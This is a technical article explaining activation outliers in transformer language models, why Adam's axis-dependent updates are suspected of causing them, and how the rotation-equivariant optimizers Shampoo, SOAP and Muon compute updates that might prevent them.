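# Muon, SOAP and Shampoo as a means of preventing activation outliers in language models

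## Activation outliers, how they are measured, and why Adam is suspected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each take in a vector of numbers for every token and add something to it. These numbers are called activations. The network computes them anew for each input, unlike its weights, which training adjusts and then leaves fixed. In most trained transformers, a few entries of the vector are tens, hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers make it hard to run a model in 4-bit arithmetic, and they hinder researchers trying to work out from the activations what a model represents.

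Activation outliers may be caused by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. Most developers train language models with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are newer optimizers that work on each weight matrix as a whole, and several research groups have tested whether models trained with them stay free of outliers.

### Outlier channels and massive activations

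The vector that runs through the stack at each token position is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is its value after block $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever the block computes. Since blocks only ever add, a large number that one block writes stays in the stream until a later block writes its negative. Each coordinate of the vector is a channel, and the number of channels, the width $d$, runs from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones.

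An outlier channel is a coordinate that is large across many inputs. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a channel as an outlier if its magnitude reaches at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the paper reports about 150,000 outlying values per input sequence, all in six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random channels.

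*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value at a single token that is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B, the largest reached 2,622 against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations appeared in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the opening token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text, and the model uses them as constants. Mean accuracy on a set of standard tests stayed at 68.9% when they were replaced with their average values, but fell to 36.8% when they were replaced with zeros.

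Outlier channels and massive activations are easy to confuse because both involve very large values in a few channels. Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition of outlier channels to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 of them, none of which carried a massive activation. A change to training could therefore remove one kind but not the other, and a measurement taken only at the first token may miss an outlier channel that matters at every other token.

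### Why one large value spoils 4-bit rounding

Quantization replaces each number with a small integer and keeps one shared scale for a group of numbers. A 4-bit integer has sixteen possible values, and the common symmetric scheme uses fifteen of them, from −7 to 7. It sets the step size from the largest magnitude in the group:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{7}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\Delta}\right).$$

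Suppose a vector has 1,000 channels, of which 999 have size 1 and one has size 100. With 4-bit levels from −7 to 7, the step is 100/7, or about 14.3. Each value of 1 is only 0.07 of a step, so all 999 round to zero. If the large entry had also been 1, the step would have been 0.143 and rounding would have left every value unchanged. With 8-bit levels from −127 to 127, the step for the original vector is 0.79, so a value of 1 becomes 0.79, an error of 21%.

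A separate scale for each token does not help, because an outlier channel is large at nearly every token. A separate scale for each channel would help, but the hardware cannot easily use one. Each output of a layer is a sum over channels, $\sum_k x_k W_{kj}$, and all the terms must share a scale for it to be factored out, leaving a sum that the hardware can compute quickly in integers. Even 8-bit rounding fails when outliers are strong enough. Dettmers and colleagues found that rounding with a single scale per tensor raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size quantized the same way. They addressed this by keeping the few outlier channels in 16 bits and multiplying everything else in 8 bits.

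Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a trained model. Its simplest form, round-to-nearest (RTN), applies only the formula above, with no sample data to calibrate the scales. W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. In a triple such as 4-4-16, the third number is the bit precision of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds during training so that the weights adapt to the rounding error. Typically, the forward pass uses the rounded numbers and the backward pass stays in high precision. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the backward pass ignores the rounding step.

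Hadamard rotation reduces an outlier by spreading it across all channels. A Hadamard matrix, suitably scaled, is a rotation (or a reflection) whose entries all equal $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. Applying it to the vector above turns the entry of 100 into a contribution of about ±3.2 to each channel. If the small entries have random signs, the largest value afterwards is between 6 and 7, and the 4-bit step drops to just under 1. Multiplying the inverse rotation into the next weight matrix keeps the output the same apart from rounding. One drawback, which He, Noci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, is that two well-known methods of this kind, QuaRot and SpinQuant, add rotations to every forward pass.

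### Three measures, and why their values do not compare

He and colleagues measure outliers by first taking the root-mean-square size of each channel $j$ over $n$ token positions, $s_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha j}^2}$, and then asking how unequal those sizes are:

$$\text{RMS kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This ratio equals 1 when all channels are the same size and approaches its maximum, $d$, when one channel is much larger than the others. For the example vector, the numerator is about 100,001 and the denominator is 10.999 squared, or about 121, which gives a ratio of about 827.

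The max-median ratio (MMR) looks at one token at a time. It divides the largest absolute activation by the median absolute activation and then averages over tokens:

$$\text{MMR} = \operatorname{mean}_\alpha \frac{\max_j |X_{\alpha j}|}{\operatorname{median}_j |X_{\alpha j}|}.$$

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, use excess kurtosis, a standard statistic for heavy tails, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations:

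$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

| Measure | Well-behaved activations | Worked vector |
|---|---|---|
| RMS kurtosis | 1 if all channels are equal in size | 827 |
| MMR | 1 if all values are equal in size; about 5 for 1,000 Gaussian values | 100 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0 for Gaussian values | 824 if the signs balance; 995 if they all agree |

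The two figures in the last row come from the same magnitudes. Excess kurtosis subtracts the mean, so it also depends on the signs of the values, while RMS kurtosis depends only on their magnitudes.

These differences are small compared with the differences in what each study measures. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) computes kurtosis and MMR for each token near the very end of the network. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) computes excess kurtosis over whole tensors and over 16-by-16 blocks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) computes a max-to-median ratio only at the token that carries the massive activations.

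Different metrics can give very different results for the same activations. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels and the input has 1,000 tokens, and every activation has size 1 except for one massive activation of size 1,000 at the first token. The max-to-median ratio (MMR) is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at the other 999, so its average is about 2, which looks harmless. The affected channel has a root-mean-square size of about 32, and the layer's RMS kurtosis is 251. Optimizers can be safely compared within one study, but across studies only the direction of an effect is comparable, and sometimes even the direction is not.

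### What outliers do to interpretability

Outlier channels make interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, harder in two ways. First, they dominate lengths and similarities. In the worked vector, the one large entry accounts for 10,000 of the squared length of 10,999, so two vectors that share this entry but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine similarity of 0.91. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this effect in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, where often only one to three "rogue" dimensions dominated the usual similarity measures. Those dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour, and putting all dimensions on a common scale revealed the similarities they had hidden. Second, large values that keep appearing on the same coordinates make those coordinates special, which contradicts the assumption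 in much theoretical work on transformers that a concept can lie along any direction of the residual stream and that individual coordinates mean nothing in particular.

There is a good argument for this assumption. Every block reads from the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the stream and multiplying the reading and writing matrices by the same rotation or its inverse changes the values in the channels but not the function the network computes. A strong feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all the channels, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each of the $d$ channels. Axes along which activations show more structure than along random directions form a privileged basis, and the question is what causes that extra structure.

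### Adam and the coordinate axes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and typical values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 0.9 and 0.999. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for having started at zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ evens out the steps, so a weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradient is steadily 1. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks every weight a little at each step (weight decay).

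This evening-out depends on the axes. Suppose two weights have gradient (1, 0.1). On the first step Adam moves each weight by $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the step has direction (1, 1) up to sign. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again moves both coordinates by $\eta$, but in the original axes this step has direction (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the first. Plain gradient descent steps along (1, 0.1) in both cases. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the coordinates only rotates its training path. Gradient descent has this property but Adam does not, because squaring the gradient's entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

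In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) showed the effect in real transformers by training pairs that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The models in each pair remained indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Singh did not measure outliers, so the experiment shows only that Adam's choice of solution depends on the axes.

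Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) connected this dependence with outlier channels in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They studied a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels with values above 6. They computed the kurtosis of each token's activations, without subtracting 3, and averaged it over tokens. A model with no privileged basis should score 3, and theirs scored far higher. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the score fell to almost exactly 3, as expected if the heavy tails are aligned with the coordinate axes.

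They then tested possible causes. Standard layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block, treats channels separately, so they substituted a version with a single scale for all channels. The tails were as heavy as before, or slightly heavier. Another possible cause was that limited floating-point precision makes it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should hurt its performance, but the change in test loss was smaller than the noise between random seeds.

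In their most telling experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with the same fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every block, so that the blocks computed in one set of axes and passed information along in another. The model trained as well as the baseline. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but activations remained just as heavy-tailed in the blocks' own axes, where the weights are stored and Adam does its scaling. In a second model, every read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, and the heavy tails nearly disappeared. Outliers therefore seem to require all the layers to share one set of axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation, but they had not tried training with a different optimizer.

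Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, swapped the optimizer. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which is rotation-equivariant. Excess kurtosis climbed past 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with gradient descent, even though that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss and so had longer to develop outliers. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive, and it probably is for a tiny model on simple text. But gradient descent differs from Adam in two respects at once: its steps do not depend on the axes, and it does not adapt its step sizes. It also trains too slowly to be a practical replacement.

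Neither experiment explains why a few channels grow so large, since dependence on the axes only makes it possible. McClendon and colleagues partly explain this for massive activations. In Pythia-410m, a public research model, they compared how strongly the gradient pushes the weights behind a large channel to grow with how strongly weight decay shrinks them. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, so it could not have kept the channel large by itself. After Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$, the push exceeded the decay, because a gradient that is small but persistent also has a small $v$. Chance appears to determine which channels benefit, as three Pythia-410m runs with different random seeds had no top-three channel in common. This is consistent with Adam's update rule, which treats the axes differently from oblique directions but applies the same rule to every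 channel, and so favours none in advance.

He and colleagues add that a larger $\epsilon$, which dampens the per-weight scaling, and a smaller learning rate both tend to reduce outliers.

### Rival explanations

Others have blamed the normalization layers, which in most models multiply each channel by its own learned gain. A large gain would make its channel stand out, much as Adam might. The single-scale test by Elhage and colleagues counts against this. He and colleagues also removed the learned gains, and that model had the highest kurtosis of the normalization variants they compared. But normalization itself does matter. When they removed the standard normalization layers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with other changes to keep training stable, peak kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the ordinary design. Both models used AdamW. He and colleagues suspect that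 normalization interacts with optimizers like Adam, in which case changing either the normalization or the optimizer might be enough to prevent outliers.

Another explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Each attention head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus tends to collect on an uninformative token such as the first, a pattern called an attention sink. To push all the other weights close to zero, a head needs widely spread scores, which large activations can produce. Dong and colleagues observed the highest scores rising from 4 to 10 during training as attention became more concentrated, and they also name the multiplicative gates in feed-forward layers as a source of outliers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one or two early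 blocks, usually feed-forward ones, and find that changing the normalization can suppress them while the sinks remain. The model of Park and colleagues also has sinks without outliers.

These accounts concern massive activations more than outlier channels, and they do not necessarily conflict with the case against Adam. One proposed benefit of a massive activation is that it protects the sink token from the gradients it receives from every token that attends to it, because normalization divides the gradient by the vector's length. McClendon and colleagues tested this by deleting individual large channels in a small model. The gradient varied with the length of the whole vector, and removing the largest channel changed that length by only about 5%. A long vector pointing in any direction would protect the token equally well, so this benefit does not explain why the length is concentrated in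 a few channels.

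## How Shampoo, SOAP and Muon compute an update, and why that could prevent outliers

Shampoo (2018), SOAP (2024) and Muon (2024) compute the update for a whole matrix at once, and their basic rules do not depend on the coordinate axes. If Adam's dependence on the axes causes outlier channels, any of the three might prevent them.

The singular value decomposition makes all three easier to follow. Let $G$ be the gradient for an $m \times n$ weight matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each output channel. Then

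$$G = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive or zero. Each term changes the layer so that inputs along $u_i$ produce more (or less) output along $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. Gradient descent makes each change in proportion to its $\sigma_i$, so the few terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ dominate the step. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that the newer optimizers all reduce this dominance.

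### Shampoo

Shampoo keeps two running averages for each weight matrix:

$$L \leftarrow \beta_2 L + (1-\beta_2)\, G G^\top, \qquad R \leftarrow \beta_2 R + (1-\beta_2)\, G^\top G.$$

$L$ is $m \times m$ and holds covariances between the rows of the gradient, without subtracting the mean. Its diagonal records how large the gradients of each input channel have been, and its other entries record which channels' gradients tend to move together. $R$ does the same for the columns. Adam has nothing that corresponds to the off-diagonal entries. Shampoo then multiplies the gradient on each side by an inverse fourth root:

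$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}.$$

The inverse fourth root of such a matrix has the same eigenvectors, but each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda^{-1/4}$. Implementations usually add a small constant to $\lambda$ first to avoid dividing by zero.

If the first gradient is $G = \mathrm{diag}(4,\ 0.01)$, with no earlier gradients to average in, then $L = R = \mathrm{diag}(16,\ 0.0001)$. Their inverse fourth roots are $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\ 10)$, and the update is $\mathrm{diag}(0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5,\ 10 \times 0.01 \times 10) = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$. The two directions get equal steps, although their gradients differed 400-fold in strength. If past gradients in the second direction had been larger, making the second entry of $L$ and $R$ 0.01, the step in that direction would be only 0.1.

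Shampoo uses $L$ and $R$ to approximate a much larger calculation. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, so a table of the covariances between all pairs of them would have a trillion entries. $L$ and $R$ together have two million.

The original version of Shampoo added up all past gradients, but most implementations now use a decaying average. Many also raise $L$ and $R$ to the power $-1/2$ instead of $-1/4$, which gave lower perplexity in every setting tested in *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Because matrix roots take a lot of computation, most implementations recompute them periodically rather than at every step. Many use grafting, which takes the direction of the step from Shampoo but its overall length from another optimizer, typically Adam.

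### SOAP

SOAP uses the same averages $L$ and $R$, but only to choose a set of axes. With $M$ for the momentum (the running average of the gradient), one step goes as follows:

1. Update $L$ and $R$. At intervals, compute their eigenvectors and store them as the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$.
2. Express the gradient and the momentum in those axes: $G' = Q_L^\top G\, Q_R$ and $M' = Q_L^\top M\, Q_R$.
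3. Apply Adam's rule there. Keep a running average $S$ of the squared entries of $G'$, and divide each entry of $M'$ by the square root of the matching entry of $S$.
4. Rotate the result $N$ back and take the step: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, Q_L N Q_R^\top$.

Khona and colleagues note that SOAP would be exactly AdamW if the eigenvectors coincided with the original axes. The eigenvectors generally differ from those axes, so each of SOAP's separate step sizes applies to a combination of many weights.

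### Muon

Muon keeps no covariances and no squared gradients. It takes the momentum matrix $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ and replaces it with $UV^\top$, which amounts to setting every nonzero singular value to 1. The result is an orthogonalized update. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It starts from $X_0 = M / \lVert M \rVert_F$, where $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats five times:

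$$X_{j+1} = 3.4445\, X_j - 4.7750\, (X_j X_j^\top) X_j + 2.0315\, (X_j X_j^\top)^2 X_j.$$

This works because $(XX^\top)X = U\Sigma^3V^\top$ and $(XX^\top)^2X = U\Sigma^5V^\top$. The singular vectors never change, and each singular value $s$ independently goes through the polynomial

$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

Over five steps, a singular value that starts at 0.1 becomes 0.340, 0.992, 0.707, 1.107 and 0.712. It moves away from 1 after the second step because $p(1)$ is 0.701. The coefficients favour speed over accuracy. The polynomial multiplies values near zero by about 3.4, so they grow quickly, but values near 1 keep moving between about 0.68 and 1.13. Very small values do not reach that range in five steps. A value that starts at 0.001 ends at 0.47, and one that starts at 0.0001 ends at about 0.05. Muon's update is therefore only approximately orthogonal.

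The approximation slightly increases training loss. In a 320-million-parameter model trained at the larger of two batch sizes, Eschenhagen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 26.08 with the iteration and 25.68 with an exact decomposition.

An orthogonalized $m \times n$ update also needs rescaling, because its entries have a root-mean-square size of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, which shrinks as the matrix grows. A common fix is to multiply the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, which makes the root-mean-square size 0.2, about the same as for Adam's updates.

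### The common core

Without running averages, Shampoo and Muon are the same algorithm. Substituting $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ into Shampoo's rule with $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$ gives

$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\, G\, (G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top.$$

SOAP gives the same update. Its axes are then the singular vectors, so the rotated gradient is the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. Adam's first step turns every nonzero entry into 1, and rotating back gives $UV^\top$. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon in the same form, as rotating the gradient by its left singular vectors, scaling every row to the same length, and rotating back.

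Eschenhagen and colleagues factor Shampoo's update into Muon's update multiplied on the left and right by correction matrices, which depend on how the current momentum compares with averages over past gradients. Muon's update has nearly equal singular values at every step, but Shampoo's has them only on average over time. Shampoo and SOAP can therefore take an unusually large step in one direction when the gradient in that direction suddenly exceeds its past level.

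### Why the axes drop out

Suppose someone rotates the coordinates of a layer's inputs and outputs. The gradient becomes $PGQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are rotation matrices, and the momentum, a weighted sum of past gradients, becomes $PMQ$. For Muon, equivariance takes two lines:

$$PMQ = (PU)\,\Sigma\,(Q^\top V)^\top \quad \text{is again a singular value decomposition, so}$$

$$\text{Muon's update for } PMQ \text{ is } (PU)(Q^\top V)^\top = P\,(UV^\top)\,Q.$$

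The new update is the old one rotated. After one step the two sets of weights still differ only by the rotation, so the next gradients do too, and the same is true at every later step of training. Singh proves that this holds exactly even for the truncated Newton–Schulz iteration, because every term in the polynomial rotates in the same way. The update therefore doesn't depend on the coordinate axes, even though it is only approximately orthogonal. He also proves it for Shampoo, whose matrices become $PLP^\top$ and $Q^\top R Q$. Their inverse roots rotate in the same way, so the inner rotations cancel when the roots multiply the gradient, which leaves the old update rotated.

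A similar cancellation occurs in SOAP. Its eigenvectors become $PQ_L$ and $Q^\top Q_R$, so the rotated gradient in step 2 is $Q_L^\top P^\top (PGQ)\, Q^\top Q_R = Q_L^\top G\, Q_R$, the same as before. The inner Adam therefore produces the same output in both runs. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the final update because Adam treats positive and negative gradients alike. The cancellation can fail when two eigenvalues are equal, because the eigenvectors are then not unique and the software has to choose among them.

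A 2 by 2 example shows the contrast with Adam. Let $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$. Adam's first step replaces every nonzero entry with its sign, which gives $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, and Muon's exact update is also $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$. Now rotate the input and output axes by 45 degrees:

$$G_{\text{rot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Adam: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Muon: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

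The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can scale a vector's length. The rotation increases the spectral norm of Adam's step from 1 to 2 but leaves Muon's at 1. Rotating Muon's step back by 45 degrees recovers $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$.

Singh traces the difference to how each optimizer measures the size of a step. Without its running averages, Adam takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among those whose entries are all between -1 and 1. Muon does the same among steps whose spectral norm, or largest singular value, is at most 1. Rotating a matrix changes its entries but not its singular values, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change Muon's limit.

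Developers usually draw each initial weight independently from the same normal distribution, so a rotated copy of the initial weight matrix is just as likely as the original. If every later training step rotates along with the weights, the trained network and its rotated copies are also equally likely. One direction of the residual stream may still become large, but it is no more likely to lie along a channel than along any other line. In 1,000 dimensions, a component of length 100 along a random line would typically have a value of about 10 in its largest channel and about 2 in the median one, instead of 100 in a single channel.

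An optimizer that depends on the axes does not necessarily produce large channels. In the 2 by 2 example, Adam takes the bigger step when the gradient is spread over all the entries. The claim that Adam produces large channels therefore still depends on the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and of Caples and Neuhaus.

### Tests of the symmetry

Singh tested the theory on the transformer pairs whose attention heads initially differed only by a rotation. After one step, the outputs of the two Adam models differed by 0.36%, while those of the two Muon models differed by about 0.00002%, which is rounding error. By step 1,500, however, the difference had grown to 85% for the Muon pair and 77% for the Adam pair.

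Singh had also trained a control pair with no rotation, in which the two copies' weights differed by a random perturbation of about $10^{-7}$. This pair ended 87% apart under Muon but only 0.0016% apart under Adam, so Muon amplified tiny numerical differences whether or not they came from a rotation. Singh suspects that the orthogonalization is the cause. This is plausible because five steps of the polynomial can multiply a very small singular value by nearly 500, even when that value is mostly rounding error. Muon's drift hardly appeared in another test, in which Singh fine-tuned small low-rank additions to a text model using higher-precision arithmetic. The Muon pair's weight changes ended within about $10^{-10}$ of each other, while the Adam pair's differed by 28%.

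A simpler problem shows that Adam's result depends on which axes are used, not on how far the starting weights are moved. The task was to reconstruct a 40 by 40 matrix, as a product of two factors, from too few measurements to determine it. Singh either rotated the factors' coordinates or only reordered the axes and flipped signs, and both changes moved the starting weights equally far. Rotation changed Adam's final matrix by about a third, while reordering and flipping left it unchanged up to rounding error. Gradient descent's final matrix was the same in every case.

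Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with gradient descent, which differ in both axis dependence and adaptive step sizes. Singh used the same problem to separate the two effects. Adam's error in recovering the hidden matrix was 0.570. Sharing one step size across each row, which restores the symmetry but keeps some adaptivity, lowered the error to 0.461. Using a single step size for all weights lowered it to 0.201. Restoring the symmetry therefore accounted for only about 30% of the total improvement. The split may differ for outliers, but if switching from Adam to Muon removes them, the symmetry may not be the only reason.

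In the transformer tests, Singh rotated coordinates inside attention heads, not in the residual stream, and did not include SOAP. The theory extends, though, to matrices whose inputs and outputs both rotate, as in a layer in the middle of a network.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied how rotating the training data affects a small two-layer network that sorts points in the plane into two classes. They proved that for any rotation, however small, there is a dataset on which a simplified Adam learns a curved boundary before the rotation and a straight, less accurate one after it. In their example, a rotation of 5.6 degrees is enough.

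DePavia and colleagues propose averaging $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of all the weights as one long vector, and training in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. They prove that, with this change, rotating the data rotates the decision boundary by exactly the same angle for any deterministic optimizer that uses only gradients. They state that the analysis extends to Shampoo and SOAP, which approximate the same matrix using $L$ and $R$. The theorem is about a classifier's decision boundary, not its activations, but it supports the claim that Adam becomes insensitive to the original axes when it runs in an eigenbasis.

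### How evenly the updates are spread

The three optimizers also limit how much of a step can go into one direction. Consider a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose update entries all have size $a$. Under Adam, the whole update can be a single term $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ with a singular value of $1{,}000a$. An ideal Muon update with entries of the same average size has 1,000 singular values of about $32a$ each. If the gradient keeps pushing the matrix toward the same output for the same input, Adam can therefore build up that response about 30 times as fast.

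Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) compared the singular values of the optimizers' updates in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*. They trained a 162-million-parameter transformer on web text for 10,000 steps with each optimizer, using the same starting weights and data order. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and two averaging constants separately for each optimizer. The largest singular value was about 12 times the average in Adam's updates, two to three times the average in SOAP's, and nearly equal to the average in Muon's.

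| Optimizer | Largest singular value relative to average | Steps needed, relative to Adam | Running time for equal steps | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | about 12 | 1 | 1 | 2.982 |
| Muon | near 1 | 0.80–0.83 | 1.07 | 2.964 |
| Shampoo, roots every 10 steps | not given | 0.80–0.83 | 3.2 | 2.963 |
| SOAP, axes every 100 steps | 2–3 | 0.71–0.74 | 1.2 | 2.946 |
| SOAP, axes every 10 steps | 2–3 | 0.66–0.68 | 3.1 | 2.939 |

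The third column gives the share of Adam's steps that each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. After multiplying by the time per step, Muon and SOAP with less frequent updates take about the same total time, 85 to 89% of Adam's, while SOAP with frequent updates takes about twice as long as Adam. Shampoo failed to converge when it recomputed its roots only every 100 steps.

SOAP reached a lower loss than Muon even though its updates had less even singular values, and extra Newton–Schulz steps did not close the gap. Frans and colleagues attribute SOAP's lead to variance adaptation, which makes updates smaller wherever the gradient is noisy. When they added it to Muon, in a variant called AdaMuon, the number of training steps needed fell to between 0.74 and 0.77 of Adam's.

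For outliers, it matters how an optimizer gets this benefit. SOAP adapts to noise in its rotated axes and so keeps the symmetry. AdaMuon divides each entry of the orthogonalized update by its own running average in the original axes, which is the kind of operation that makes Adam depend on those axes. A version of SOAP that saves computation by rotating only the input side of each matrix has a similar drawback. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, its output side is the residual stream, so this version still applies Adam's scaling along the stream's channels. Frans and colleagues found that rotating only the input side barely affected the loss. Someone who chose among these variants by training loss alone could therefore unknowingly give up the property that might prevent outliers.

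Grafting also breaks the symmetry, though less severely. In the 2 by 2 example, Adam's step has length 1 before the rotation and 2 after it, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A Shampoo update scaled to this length would point in the right direction both times but be twice as long after the rotation. Muon's usual scaling factor depends only on the shape of the matrix, so it doesn't break the symmetry.

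### Where a transformer still has preferred axes

The symmetry argument assumes that an equivariant rule trains every weight and that the network has no preferred axes. Weight decay fits this assumption because it shrinks all directions equally, but several parts of a real transformer violate it.

Developers normally apply Muon or SOAP only to the matrices inside the blocks. They leave Adam to train the embedding matrix, which supplies the first value of the residual stream for each token, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. Frans and colleagues did this, and Gong and colleagues describe it as common practice. Adam therefore still gives separate step sizes to individual channels at both ends of the stream. Developers do this more from habit than necessity. Gong and colleagues trained every matrix with their own rotation-based optimizer and closely matched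 or beat the mixed arrangement. Park and colleagues keep Adam for the embedding but separate it from the stream with a learned matrix called EmbProj.

Normalization layers break the symmetry by multiplying each channel by its own learned gain, because stretching channel 7 and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then stretching channel 7. Dividing a vector by its root-mean-square size preserves the symmetry, because a rotation does not change the vector's length. The gains usually all start at 1, so the break is absent at first and grows as they move apart. The gains are also usually trained with Adam. He et al. found that removing the gains did not help under Adam, but in a model trained with Muon they may be one of the largest remaining breaks. SSNorm removes this break by using a single gain for all channels.

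Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each hidden channel separately, so their hidden channels have preferred axes under any optimizer. For example, rotating the activations before setting negative entries to zero gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. These axes don't carry over directly to the residual stream, because a full weight matrix separates it from the hidden channels. But the hidden activations are also inputs to a matrix multiplication, so a model with 4-bit activations has to round them too.

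Rotary position encoding does something similar inside attention. It groups the channels of each query and key vector into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position and changes at a different rate for each pair. A rotation that mixes channels from different pairs no longer leaves the attention scores unchanged. Rotary encoding is not applied to the value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on.

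The embeddings and the gains are therefore the breaks that act directly on the residual stream, where researchers usually look for outlier channels.

### What equivariance leaves open

An equivariant optimizer does not favor the coordinate axes, but it can still produce a very large component along some other direction. Such a component can spoil 4-bit rounding without raising the usual outlier measures. Suppose every channel of a vector holds 95 from one large component, plus or minus 1 from the rest of the signal. The entries are then all 94 or 96, and both the RMS kurtosis and the max-median ratio are almost exactly 1, the best possible value. The 4-bit step is 96/7, or 13.7, so both 94 and 96 round to seven steps and the smaller part of the signal is lost. A Hadamard rotation does not reliably help, because it may leave the large component spread out or gather it into a few channels,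 creating the outliers it was supposed to remove.

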